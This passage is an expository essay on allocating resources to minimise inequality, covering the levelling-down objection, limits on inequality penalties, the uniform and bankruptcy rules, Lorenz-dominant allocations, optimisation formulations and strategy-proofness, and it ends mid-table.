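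Someone who prefers an index can reply that welfare weights require a lot of information. The price of 0.40 depends on the assumption that the average weight is 1.5 − r, and Dworczak lists as an open problem what to do when the designer doesn't know this relationship. The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation require only the list of amounts, and any recipient can check the calculation.

The Gini coefficient also contains welfare weights, which fall in equal steps from the person who receives the least to the person who receives the most. These rank weights depend on how much a person gets in this allocation, while Dworczak's weights depend on how much the person needs money. If the allocation is most of what people have, as with food rations in a famine, the two sets of weights will often be similar. If rich and poor people compete for something small, such as hiking permits, a person's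 rank in the allocation is weak evidence of their need, and even rough weights based on need seem a better guide.

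## Can minimising inequality make everyone worse off?

Minimising inequality can make everyone worse off if the total is not fixed. If three people get 1 unit each, the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation of shares are both 0. If they get 9, 10 and 10 units, the Gini coefficient is 0.023 and the standard deviation of shares is 0.016. A designer who minimises either measure would therefore choose the first allocation over the second, although everyone gets at least nine times as much under the second.

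### Fixed and variable totals

Minimising inequality can't make everyone worse off if the designer has to hand out a fixed total, because one person can then lose only if someone else gains. For example, dividing 29 units equally among three people gives each about 9.67, which is worse than (9, 10, 10) for two of them but better for the third.

Even when the stock is fixed, the total allocated can vary, because the designer may leave some of the stock unused. If two people need laptops and three are available, giving one person the spare produces the allocation (1, 2), which has a Gini coefficient of 0.167. Leaving the spare unused produces (1, 1), which has a coefficient of 0. The total also varies when people produce what they share. If three farmers grow 29 sacks when each keeps their own crop, but only 3 when they have to pool it, the rule that minimises inequality leaves all three hungry.

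Utilities can cause the same problem even when the stock is divisible. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) discusses people who differ in how much they gain from a resource and how much they can use. For example, a tutor might have 11 hours for two pupils. The first gains 1 point per hour. The second gains 0.1 points per hour and can use at most 5 hours, so gains at most 0.5 points. To equalise the gains, the tutor can teach the first pupil for at most half an hour and must leave at least 5.5 hours unused. A rule that only maximises the smallest gain would allow the tutor either to give those hours to the first pupil or to leave them unused. The Gini coefficient and the standard deviation both increase if the first pupil gets them.

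When the total can vary, minimising the standard deviation of amounts also favours allocations with smaller totals, even if the shares are the same, because the standard deviation isn't scale-invariant.

### Equalising a cost

When the amounts are burdens, low inequality can mean that most people bear a large one. Walsh (2025), in *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, considers where to put a facility on a street of length 1. Suppose three people live in the middle and one at each end, and each person's utility is 1 minus their distance from the facility.

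| Position of facility | Distances | Gini of distances | Gini of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A quarter of the way along | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Three people would have no journey if the facility were in the middle, so that seems the obvious place for it. But the Gini coefficient of distances is higher there than at an end, so minimising it moves the facility away from most people. This happens because the coefficient divides by the average distance, which is only 0.2 with the facility in the middle, compared with 0.5 at an end. The differences between people's distances are also smaller on average with the facility in the middle, but they shrink proportionally less.

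Walsh proposes using utilities instead, which repairs only part of the problem. The gaps stay the same, but the coefficient now divides by the average utility, which is highest in the middle. This puts the middle ahead of the ends, as it should. Walsh says that it also makes the middle the best position of all, but this is wrong, because the table shows a lower score on both versions for a facility a quarter of the way along. Moving there from the middle brings one person closer, takes the other four further away, and raises total travel from 1 to 1.75. The standard deviation is the same for distances and utilities, and it is lowest about 0.31 of the way along.

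Minimising inequality can make everyone worse off if the facility doesn't have to be on the street. Ogryczak (2005), in *Inequality Measures and Equitable Locations*, notes that a facility at or near infinity serves everybody almost equally. If the facility is ten street-lengths away, directly opposite the middle, three people travel 10 street-lengths and the other two travel 10.01. The Gini coefficient and standard deviation of these distances are both close to zero.

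### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers discuss a similar problem with the value of equality itself. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, considers the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. This view implies that it is in one way better when inequality disappears, even if a natural disaster removes it by destroying the extra resources of the better-off and helps nobody. It also implies that if half of all people are blind, it would be in one way better if the others lost their sight too. Parfit says that many people find these implications absurd, and calls this the levelling-down objection.

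Someone who cares only about equality, whom Parfit calls a pure egalitarian, has to say that the disaster is better overall. A designer who minimises an index and nothing else is in the same position. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can say that levelling down is worse overall. Parfit compares three outcomes, measured in well-being:

- Everyone is at 150.
- Half are at 199 and half at 200.
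- Half are at 101 and half at 200.

A pure egalitarian likes the equal outcome best. Most people who value both equality and well-being would prefer 199 and 200 to the equal outcome, and the equal outcome to 101 and 200. But they still have to say that levelling down is better in one respect, and the objection is to that claim.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that making some people worse off and nobody better off can improve a world in one respect, by reducing inequality. He argues that it is unfair, and therefore bad, that some people are blind through no fault of their own while others can see, so a world in which everyone is blind is better in terms of fairness. Temkin doesn't think anyone should blind the sighted, because equality is only one of the things that matter. Other ideals also have terrible implications when nothing else counts. Maximising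 utility, for example, could require torturing an innocent person to give enough other people a tiny benefit.

According to Temkin, the objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse or better than another unless it is worse or better for someone. To show that the Slogan is false, he appeals to the idea that people should fare as they deserve. He compares a world where saints do well and sinners do badly with one where the saints do just as well and the sinners do better. Nobody is worse off in the second world, but many people would say that it is worse in one respect. If an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, inequality could make an outcome worse in this way.

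Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that the objection doesn't depend on the Slogan. One can agree that keeping a promise may be better even when it benefits nobody, and still find it unbelievable that universal blindness would be an improvement in any way. This reply seems correct. Temkin removes one argument against levelling down, but people can still find the blindness example incredible. Parfit thinks the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

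*Inequality, injustice and levelling down (2008)* offers egalitarians another way to avoid endorsing levelling down. It argues that the principle of equality, properly understood, favours states in which everyone is better off over states in which everyone is worse off. On that understanding, (9, 10, 10) is better than (1, 1, 1) even by the standard of equality, and neither the Gini coefficient nor the standard deviation measures what egalitarians care about.

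These views disagree about whether inequality should count at all, but none supports minimising an index alone when the total can vary. Parfit's alternative, the Priority View, is that we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to mountaineers finding it harder to breathe higher up, whether or not anyone is below them. By contrast, the Gini coefficient weights each person's allocation only by how many people have more and how many have less.

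The objection is weaker when an amount matters only relative to what others have. If shares carry votes, for example, cancelling some of the largest holder's votes benefits everyone else, because their unchanged holdings now carry more influence.

### How much weight can inequality have?

Someone who values both equality and larger amounts could maximise the mean minus a penalty for inequality. Two natural objectives are

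μ(1 − λG) and μ − λ × (standard deviation of amounts),

where λ is the weight on inequality. With λ = 1, the first is the Sen mean, μ(1 − G). If λ is too large, these objectives can fall after a Pareto improvement, and the levelling-down problem returns.

To find the limit for the Gini coefficient, suppose the person ranked k from the bottom gains a small amount δ and nobody loses. The mean rises by δ/n. From the ranked formula, μG rises by δ(2k − n − 1)/n², so the objective changes by

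(δ/n) × (1 − λ(2k − n − 1)/n).

This is smallest for the richest person (k = n), where it is non-negative if and only if λ ≤ n/(n − 1). Any Pareto improvement can be split into a series of small gains by one person at a time, so when λ is below this limit, every Pareto improvement raises the objective. When λ equals the limit, a gain for the richest person leaves the objective unchanged.

For the standard deviation, the rate of change depends on the person's amount. If σ is the standard deviation of amounts, a small gain for someone with xk changes the objective by

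(δ/n) × (1 − λ(xk − μ)/σ).

We therefore need to know how many standard deviations above the mean anyone can be. If one person is d above the mean, the others' deviations from it sum to −d, so the squares of those deviations sum to at least d²/(n − 1). Adding d² and dividing by n shows that the variance is at least d²/(n − 1), so d is at most σ√(n − 1). The objective therefore never falls after a Pareto improvement if λ ≤ 1/√(n − 1). If λ is larger, the objective falls when everyone starts with the same amount and one person gains.

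These limits can differ a lot. Suppose five people have (10, 10, 10, 10, 20), and the richest person's amount rises to 25 while the others keep theirs. With λ = 1, the results are:

| Richest person's amount | Mean | μG | Standard deviation of amounts | μ(1 − G) | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 1.6 | 4 | 10.4 | 8 |
| 25 | 13 | 2.4 | 6 | 10.6 | 7 |

The Gini objective rises and the standard deviation objective falls. With five people, the limit on λ is 1.25 for the Gini coefficient but only 0.5 for the standard deviation. With a hundred people, the limits are 1.01 and 0.10.

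Ogryczak proves a more general theorem in *Bicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation* that gives both limits. It applies to measures of spread that double when all amounts double and stay the same when everyone receives the same additional amount. The spread of the average of two allocations must also never exceed the average of their spreads. The mean minus a penalty of λ times such a measure never falls after a Pareto improvement if the penalty never exceeds the difference between the mean and the smallest amount. The penalty is largest relative to this difference when one person has everything, so the limits on λ are 1 divided by the largest possible Gini coefficient or CV. The variance fails the first condition because it quadruples when all amounts double. If amounts have no upper limit, then for any positive weight on the variance, a further gain for the richest person counts as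 a loss once that person has enough.

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, raises a related problem for a measure that Temkin favours, the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. If n people each have 1 unit and one of them gets another, the sum rises from 0 to n − 1, although the total gain is only 1 unit. Unless inequality is given almost no weight, the equal outcome will rank higher in a large enough population. Gustafsson points out that the Gini coefficient avoids this problem. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean leads to a milder version of it, because the weight on the standard deviation can be at most 1/√(n − 1), which also shrinks towards zero as n grows.

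In large groups, the limits on λ also restrict how much one can sacrifice for equality. Parfit asks for which N we would prefer everyone at 150 to half at N and half at 200, and suggests that the choice may be hard when N is between about 120 and 150. Under the Gini objective, the two outcomes tie when N = 200(1 + λ)/(2 + λ), so this range corresponds to λ from 0.5 to 2. With a hundred people, the limit on λ puts the tie at 134 at most, so anyone who would choose equality when N is 140 must either drop this objective or let it reject some Pareto improvements. Under the standard deviation objective, the tie is even lower, at 109 at most.

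The limit for the Gini coefficient also applies to average welfare in Fehr and Schmidt's model. This average is μ(1 − λG) with λ = (α + β) × n/(n − 1), where α and β are the weights on being behind and being ahead. Average welfare therefore respects Pareto improvements in amounts if and only if α + β ≤ 1, whatever the number of people. When the richest person gains 1 unit, they lose β from being further ahead and the others lose α in total from being further behind, so total welfare changes by 1 − α − β.

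With α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, giving the richest person in (1, 2, 3, 4) one more unit lowers average welfare from 1.5 to 1.45. This may be correct, because if the three others really are less happy, the change is a Pareto improvement in amounts but not in utilities. A designer who believes the model should accept the result, while one who thinks envy shouldn't count needs to keep α + β at or below 1.

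### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is to discard every allocation for which a Pareto improvement exists and then choose the one with the least inequality. This rules out (1, 1, 1) when (9, 10, 10) is available, and doesn't require a value for λ. But it can still impose large losses on some people for a very small gain to another. If the options are (10, 10, 10) and (9.9, 100, 100), neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both remain, and minimising either measure selects the first. One person then gets 0.1 more than under the second allocation, and the other two get 90 less each.

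Ogryczak uses a stricter test that also allows Pigou-Dalton transfers and ignores who gets which amount. For example, neither (3, 4) nor (6, 3) is a Pareto improvement on the other, because each is better for one person. If who gets which amount doesn't matter, (6, 3) is equivalent to (3, 6), which gives the poorer person as much as (3, 4) and the richer person more. The stricter test therefore removes (3, 4), although it has the lower Gini coefficient. The test doesn't help with the choice between (10, 10, 10) and (9.9, 100, 100), because the poorest person has slightly more in the first.

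Another option is to cap the index and maximise the total subject to the cap. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2022) covers both this approach and the use of a penalty. A cap is easy to announce and check, but it can be wasteful. Suppose four people can use at most 10 units each and a fifth can use up to 30, and there is enough for everyone. If the Gini coefficient may not exceed 0.1, the fifth person can have only 17.1 units, and the other 12.9 go to waste. Choosing only among efficient allocations would give the fifth person all 30, and so would maximising μ(1 − λG) with λ below 1.25.

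A combined objective avoids waste if λ is below the limit, and it weighs small gains against large losses. With λ = 1, the objective is mean utility times (1 − G), which gives (9.9, 100, 100) a score of 49.9 and (10, 10, 10) a score of 10. In Walsh's example, the score is 0.34 with the facility at an end, 0.57 at the quarter point and 0.68 in the middle, so the facility goes in the middle, where most people live.

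Choosing λ is difficult. Chen and Hooker object that such weights are hard to interpret, particularly when the two parts of the objective have different units. The units can also affect whether an objective rises after a Pareto improvement. Suppose five people have £5 each and one of them gets another £1. The mean minus 10G falls from 5 to 4.89 if we count in pounds, but rises from 500 to 519.7 if we count in pence. Using μ(1 − λG) avoids this problem because μ and μG are both in the same units as the amounts.

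Some researchers multiply the total by 1 − G, which sets λ = 1. The AI Economist, which Salesforce researchers presented in 2020, trained simulated tax policies to maximise output multiplied by 1 minus a Gini coefficient. Chen and Hooker ask why λ = 1 should suit every problem. Comparing the value of a unit to the poorest person with its value to the richest can make λ easier to interpret. Among five people, a unit is worth 2.3 times as much to the poorest as to the richest when λ = 0.5, and nine times as much when λ = 1. A designer can ask recipients which ratio seems reasonable.

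Plotting the mean against inequality to show decision-makers a range of trade-offs can keep options that are worse for everyone. Ogryczak compares (0, 0) with (2, 8). The second has a higher mean and the first has less inequality, so neither is ruled out. Plotting the mean against μ(1 − G) instead rules out (0, 0), because it scores zero on both measures while (2, 8) scores 5 and 3.5.

Instead of using an inequality index, a designer who accepts the Priority View can add up a function of each person's utility that rises more slowly as utility increases. Chen and Hooker describe a family of such functions called alpha fairness, in which a parameter, α (unrelated to Fehr and Schmidt's), sets the priority for the worse-off. The function is the logarithm when α = 1 and −1/u when α = 2, where u is the person's utility. Every Pareto improvement raises the sum, so α needs no limit. With α = 1, the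 sum is slightly higher for two people at 100 and 200 than for two people both at 140, but with α = 2 it is lower.

Chen and Hooker consider it anomalous that alpha fairness can rate an equal allocation no higher than an extremely unequal one. With α = 2, the allocation (10, 10) ties with (5.26, 100). This is a problem only for those who think the gap itself is bad. On the Priority View, the gap doesn't matter in itself, and the richer person's gain of 90 can make up for the poorer person's loss of 4.74.

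## Which allocation has the least inequality, and how is it found?

If one feasible allocation Lorenz-dominates all the others with the same total, it has both the lowest Gini coefficient and the lowest standard deviation, so the designer doesn't have to choose between the two measures. Equal division is the obvious example, but a Lorenz-dominant allocation can also exist when equal division is impossible or wasteful. In several well-known problems, the designer can find it with a simple rule.

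### The uniform rule

Suppose three people have to divide 9 units, and their preferred amounts are 1, 3 and 8. Each is worse off the further their share is from their preferred amount, whether above or below it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. De Frutos and Massó (1995), in *More on the Uniform Allocation Rule*, give the example of workers who share the hours needed to finish a task. Each earns an hourly wage but finds long hours increasingly tiring, so each has a preferred number of hours.

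Equal division, (3, 3, 3), is inefficient here. The first person has 2 units too many and the third has 5 too few, so moving 2 units from the first to the third would make both better off. When the preferred amounts add up to more than the stock, an allocation is efficient if nobody gets more than they want. When they add up to less, and the whole stock must be handed out, it is efficient if nobody gets less than they want.

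The uniform rule gives everyone their preferred amount up to a common cap, c, and sets the cap so that the whole stock is used. Here 1 + 3 + c = 9, so the cap is 5 and the allocation is (1, 3, 5). If there were 15 units, the rule would use a common floor instead and give (3.5, 3.5, 8).

| Allocation of 9 units | Efficient? | Gini coefficient | Standard deviation of amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: (3, 3, 3) | No | 0 | 0 |
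| Uniform rule: (1, 3, 5) | Yes | 0.296 | 1.63 |
| Proportional to preferred amounts: (0.75, 2.25, 6) | Yes | 0.389 | 2.21 |

No efficient allocation is more equal than (1, 3, 5). An efficient allocation gives the first person at most 1 unit and the first two people at most 4 between them. The poorest person therefore has at most 1 unit, and the poorest two have at most 4. The uniform rule's allocation, (1, 3, 5), reaches both limits, so no efficient allocation has a higher Lorenz curve at any point.

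De Frutos and Massó prove that this holds for any number of people, and that no other rule always selects the efficient allocation that Lorenz-dominates the rest. Part of their argument is that if two people both get less than they want and one has more than the other, a small transfer from the one with more to the one with less keeps the allocation efficient and makes it more equal. In the Lorenz-dominant allocation, everyone who gets less than they want must therefore get the same amount.

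Schummer and Thomson (1997), in *Two derivations of the uniform rule and an application to bankruptcy*, show that the uniform rule's allocation has the smallest variance of any efficient allocation and the smallest gap between the largest and smallest amounts. Both results fit with Lorenz dominance, because a dominant allocation has the highest possible minimum and the lowest possible maximum.

The uniform rule is also strategy-proof. In the example, the first two people get what they want. The third gets 5 units, would still get 5 by claiming to want 20, and would get less by claiming to want less than 5. Under proportional division, claiming to want 20 would raise the third person's amount from 6 to 7.5. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that no other rule is efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof.

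### Equal awards or equal losses

The uniform rule equalises the amounts people get, but their shortfalls can still differ. In the example, the third person is 3 units short and the others are not short. These differences matter more when the preferred amounts are claims, as when a court divides a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors.

If creditors claim 1, 3 and 8 units and only 9 are available, the constrained equal awards rule gives each creditor the same amount, capped at their claim. The result is again (1, 3, 5), and Schummer and Thomson show that similar minimisation problems lead to this rule. The constrained equal losses rule instead subtracts the same amount from every claim, except that nobody receives less than zero.

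| Rule | Awards | Gini of awards | Losses | Gini of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | (1, 3, 5) | 0.296 | (0, 0, 3) | 0.667 |
| Proportional | (0.75, 2.25, 6) | 0.389 | (0.25, 0.75, 2) | 0.389 |
| Constrained equal losses | (0, 2, 7) | 0.519 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Arin and Benito-Ostolaza note in *The Lexmax Rule for Bankruptcy Problems* that only the constrained equal awards rule is Lorenz-maximal for awards, and only the constrained equal losses rule is Lorenz-maximal for losses. They also combine awards and losses in one list and vary the weight given to losses. Only the proportional rule remains undominated for every weighting that counts both. A court therefore can't use an inequality measure to choose a rule until someone decides what should be equal.

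### Sharing what a group produces

Dutta and Ray's egalitarian solution applies to people who produce something together and could leave if unhappy with their shares. It starts with the group that has the highest output per member and gives each member that average. It then takes the people who would add the most per head to this group, gives each of them the average of what they add, and continues until everyone has a share. This produces the division (4, 4, 1) in the earlier example, where two of the three people could produce 8 units together without the third.

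Dutta and Ray proved that in convex games, where a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, this allocation Lorenz-dominates every other allocation in the core. The core is the set of allocations that give no group less than it could produce alone.

The same procedure leads to the uniform rule. De Frutos and Massó define the value of a group as the least it can get in any efficient allocation, which is what remains after everyone else gets their preferred amount. With 9 units and preferred amounts of 1, 3 and 8, the third person alone has a value of 9 − 1 − 3 = 5, the highest value per person of any group. Adding the second person raises the value by 3, and adding the first raises it by 1, so the procedure gives (1, 3, 5). The game is only a device for the proof, because nobody can leave with these units.

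### When does a Lorenz-dominant allocation exist?

In each of these problems, the constraints on the allocation are caps on what groups of recipients can get in total. Write f(A) for the cap on group A. In the uniform-rule example, f(A) is the sum of the group's preferred amounts or 9, whichever is smaller. The caps are submodular, which means that adding a person to a larger group raises its cap by no more than adding them to a smaller group within it:

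f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B).

For example, the first person raises the cap by 1 when alone, but by 0 when joining the other two, who could already use all 9 units.

Mathematicians call the set of allocations that respect such caps and use up the whole stock a base polyhedron, and every base polyhedron contains a Lorenz-dominant allocation. Other sets can contain one too, as any set that includes equal division does. Suppose people already hold some of the good, and the designer wants to equalise their final holdings. Among bounded, closed and convex feasible sets, only base polyhedra guarantee a Lorenz-dominant result whatever people hold at the start, as Schoot Uiterkamp (2022) shows in *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*.

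Similar results hold for whole units. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) proves that a base polyhedron with whole-number caps always includes a Lorenz-dominant whole-unit allocation. *Decreasing Minimization on M-convex Sets* (2020) adds that an allocation that no local change can improve is optimal and minimises the sum of squares. A designer can therefore find an optimal allocation by making small improvements until none remain. Several allocations may be equally good. For example, when three people divide 10 units, the most equal split gives 4 to any one of them and 3 to each of the others.

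The guarantee no longer holds if the allocation has to respect two separate systems of caps. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I* (2018) gives an example equivalent to this one. Four people have 2, 0, 1 and 1 units, and two more units must go either to the first two people or to the last two, one each. The results are (3, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2, 2). The first has the higher minimum and the second has the lower maximum, so neither dominates. The two allocations are mirror images around their mean of 1.5, so they have the same Gini coefficient and the same standard deviation.

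Without a Lorenz-dominant allocation, the two measures can also lead to different choices. Suppose a charity can give three people (5, 10, 15) through one programme, (7, 7, 16) through another, or any mixture of the two. If the second programme has a weight of w, the allocation is

(5 + 2w, 10 − 3w, 15 + w).

The range determines the Gini coefficient for three recipients. Here the range is 10 − w, so the coefficient is lowest when w = 1, which gives the allocation (7, 7, 16). The squared distances from the mean sum to 50 − 10w + 14w², which is lowest when w = 5/14, so the standard deviation is lowest at about (5.7, 8.9, 15.4).

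### Calculating the minimum for divisible goods

When no simple rule gives the answer, a designer can use standard optimisation software. The Gini coefficient seems awkward because it contains absolute values, but one can replace each gap with a variable that has to be at least as large as the difference in both directions. With a fixed total, minimising the sum of these variables minimises the coefficient. For the uniform-rule example, the problem is to minimise v12 + v13 + v23 subject to:

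- v12 ≥ x1 − x2 and v12 ≥ x2 − x1
- v13 ≥ x1 − x3 and v13 ≥ x3 − x1
- v23 ≥ x2 − x3 and v23 ≥ x3 − x2
- x1 + x2 + x3 = 9
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 8

Minimising lowers each v until it equals the actual gap. At the solution, (1, 3, 5), the gaps sum to 8, and dividing by n²μ = 27 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.296. The objective and constraints are all linear, so this is a linear programme, which software can solve even when it is very large. The number of gaps grows quickly with the number of recipients, though, and a thousand recipients have 499,500.

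If the total can vary, the Gini coefficient is a ratio of two quantities that both depend on the allocation. Chen and Hooker handle this with a change of variable from linear-fractional programming. Multiply every amount by a new variable, t, chosen so that the mean becomes 1, and write yi = t·xi. This leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged and makes its denominator constant. Suppose the three people keep the same upper limits, but the total only has to be at least 9. The problem is to minimise (v12 + v13 + v23)/9 subject to:

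- the same six conditions on the gaps, with y in place of x
- y1 + y2 + y3 = 3
- 3 ≥ 9t and t ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ y1 ≤ t, 0 ≤ y2 ≤ 3t and 0 ≤ y3 ≤ 8t

This is also a linear programme, and its solution is y = (1/3, 1, 5/3) with t = 1/3. Dividing y by t gives (1, 3, 5). Without the condition on the total, giving everyone the same amount, up to 1 unit, would achieve a Gini coefficient of 0, which is another form of the levelling-down problem.

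When the total is fixed, minimising x1² + x2² + x3² under the same limits on the amounts also minimises the standard deviation, and no gap variables are needed. If the total can vary, the same change of variable works for the coefficient of variation (CV), and the quantity to minimise becomes (y1 − 1)² + (y2 − 1)² + (y3 − 1)². The CV is the square root of a third of this sum, so the same allocation minimises both. With linear constraints, the standard deviation and CV problems are both convex quadratic programmes, so any allocation that is better than all those close to it is the best overall. Chen and Hooker note that efficient software exists for such problems.

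So the choice between the measures makes little practical difference to how hard the calculation is, as long as the good is divisible.

### Objects that cannot be divided

Indivisible goods are easy to allocate if each person values all the objects they want equally and the others not at all. Suppose Ann wants objects a, b and c, Bob wants c and d, and Cat wants only d. If Ann has a, b and c and Bob has d, they have 3, 1 and 0 useful objects. Ann has nothing that Cat wants, but she can give c to Bob, who can then give d to Cat. This chain of transfers leaves them with 2, 1 and 1 useful objects and lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.17.

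*Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) considers allocations in which every object that someone wants goes to a person who wants it. It shows that such an allocation is optimal if and only if no chain leads from one person to another who has at least two fewer objects. This holds for every measure that satisfies anonymity and the transfer principle, so the same allocations minimise the Gini coefficient and the sum of squares. An algorithm can find an optimal allocation in time at most proportional to m²n, for m objects and n people. The number of objects a person receives may differ between optimal allocations, but by at most one.

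The same allocation minimizes both the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation, but the two measures can rank other allocations differently. Zhu and colleagues point out that (0, 5, 9) has a lower sum of squares than (2, 2, 10) but a higher sum of pairwise gaps.

A Lorenz-dominant allocation also exists under a slightly more general condition, in which each extra object adds either 0 or 1 to a person's utility and never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one. *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) proves this and describes a strategy-proof mechanism that finds such an allocation.

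If objects can have many different values, the problem becomes much harder, even for two people who agree on what each object is worth. Endriss shows this using Partition, the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose one person holds all the objects, and the designer asks whether reallocating them could bring the gap between the two people below a given threshold. If the values are whole numbers and the threshold is 1, the gap must be zero, so answering the question means solving Partition. Partition is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input.

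For example, suppose two people share five objects worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. A natural method is to hand them out from most to least valuable, always giving the next one to the person with the lower total. This gives one person 8, 5 and 4, and the other 7 and 6, for totals of 17 and 13. Moving any single object leaves the gap the same or widens it, but exchanging the 8 for the 6 gives both people 15. With money, the first person could have given the second 2 units, but no object here is worth 2.

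Even finding out whether any Pigou-Dalton transfer is available can be difficult. Endriss finds that the difficulty depends on how people describe their preferences. If each person lists every bundle they care about with its value, and counts only the best one they receive, a computer can check all the pairs of bundles quickly. If people instead bid on several bundles and add up the values of those they win, the problem is NP-hard. But the first method can require extremely long lists, so it shifts some of the work from the computer to the people who write them.

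For more than two people, Schneckenburger, Dorn and Endriss (2022) show in *Minimising inequality in multiagent resource allocation* that deciding whether a perfectly equal allocation exists is NP-hard, even if everyone values the objects identically. Their proof uses a problem related to Partition called 3-Partition, which asks whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. Unlike Partition, the allocation problem remains hard when the values are small whole numbers. Their paper is about Atkinson's index, but the result also applies to the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation, because all three are zero only when everyone's utility is the same.

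### Integer programming

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and software can often solve problems of moderate size. Endriss formulates the search as an integer programme, in which many of the decisions are variables that can be only 0 or 1. Suppose three people have each submitted values for two bundles. The programme uses:

- six variables for whether each person receives each of their bundles, with at most one bundle per person
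- nine variables for whether each person has each rank, with one person per rank and one rank per person
- eighteen variables that combine the first two kinds, so that the programme can work out the utility at each rank

Further constraints put the utilities in order, u1 ≤ u2 ≤ u3, and calculate the running totals u1, u1 + u2 and u1 + u2 + u3, which are the heights of the Lorenz curve before dividing by total utility. Each running total must be at least as high as under the current allocation, and at least one must be higher. No two people can receive the same object. Among the allocations that meet these conditions, the programme finds the one with the largest sum of running totals.

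Endriss says that this minimises the Gini coefficient, but that is true only when total utility is fixed. The sum of running totals is proportional to

μ × (1 − G × n/(n + 1)),

which also rises with the mean. Starting from utilities of (1, 2), for example, the programme would choose (2, 8) over (2, 2), since the running totals sum to 12 for the first and 6 for the second. The Gini coefficient is 0.3 for (2, 8) and 0 for (2, 2). This is probably what most designers would want, because the weight on G is below the limit at which Pareto improvements start to count as losses. But someone who wants the lowest possible Gini coefficient needs a different objective.

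### Improving an allocation through local deals

A designer could let people exchange objects in small groups and allow only deals that reduce inequality, instead of solving the whole problem centrally. Schneckenburger and colleagues studied this approach for the version of Atkinson's index that compares the geometric mean of utilities with the ordinary mean.

The first difficulty is that the people in a deal may not be able to tell whether it reduces inequality. Suppose two people exchange objects and their utilities rise from 3 and 2 to 5 each. If a third person has a utility of 6, Atkinson's index falls from 0.099 to 0.004. If the third person has a utility of 2, it rises from 0.019 to 0.079. The Gini coefficient also falls in the first case, from 0.242 to 0.042, and rises in the second, from 0.095 to 0.167.

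If everyone knows the mean utility and the number of people, those in a deal can work out the new mean and how much the geometric mean changes, and so whether the deal lowers Atkinson's index. If people make only deals that lower the index, the process must end, because there are finitely many allocations and none can occur twice. It ends at an allocation with the lowest possible index, because from any other allocation some deal leads straight to one.

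Schneckenburger and colleagues suspect that the Gini coefficient would be harder to minimise in this way, and a small example supports them. Three people have 2, 10 and 20 units, and the middle one gives 1 unit to each of the others, making the amounts 3, 8 and 21. If a fourth person has 5 units, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.399 to 0.385. If the fourth person has 15, it rises from 0.314 to 0.324. The direction depends on where the fourth person ranks, and knowing the mean doesn't help because the deal leaves the total unchanged in both cases. The standard deviation is easier to handle because, with a fixed total, it falls exactly when the deal reduces the sum of the squares of the amounts involved. Here that sum rises from 504 to 514, so the standard deviation rises wherever the fourth person ranks.

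Small deals may also not be enough to reduce inequality. Suppose three people each hold one object, worth 2, 3 and 4 to its owner. Each would value the next person's object at 100, and the remaining person's object no more than their own. If all three trade at once, each can get the object they value at 100. But if only two of them swap, one person has 100 and the others have at most 4, so inequality rises. Giving someone two objects leaves another person with none, which also raises inequality. The only deal that reduces it involves all three people and all three objects. Schneckenburger and colleagues prove that, for Atkinson's index, any deal, however many people and objects it involves, can be the only one that reduces inequality for some set of preferences.

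The process can also take a very long time. With n people and m objects there are nᵐ possible allocations, and in the worst case the deals pass through all of them. For three people and ten objects, that is 59,048 deals. Restricting preferences helps only a little. If two people agree that ten objects are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, every way of splitting the objects produces a different gap, and it can take up to 511 deals to reach the most equal split. The same holds for the Gini coefficient and the standard deviation, because with two people and a fixed total, every measure that obeys the transfer principle depends only on the gap. A single well-chosen deal could reach the same split. Schneckenburger and colleagues suggest using simulations to find out how serious these obstacles are in practice.

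## Can a mechanism minimise inequality when participants can misreport?

A designer who wants to equalise utilities has to know them, but usually only the recipients do. If the designer asks, people can often gain by understating how much they benefit. Suppose two researchers share 12 hours of computer time. The first gains 1 unit of utility per hour and the second gains 2. Giving them 8 and 4 hours equalises their utilities at 8. But if the second researcher claims to gain only 1 unit per hour, the rule gives each 6 hours. The second researcher's true utility rises to 12 and the first researcher's falls to 6. The Gini coefficient of the reported utilities is 0, but the Gini coefficient of the true utilities is 0.17.

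The uniform rule is strategy-proof partly because it evens out amounts, which the designer can observe, and not utilities.

### Two people and two items

*Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* (Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh, 2018) proves that a mechanism that minimises the Gini coefficient of reported utilities is not strategy-proof. The proof needs only two people, say Ann and Bob, and two items, say a book and a lamp. The book is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and the lamp is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob.

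| Allocation | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
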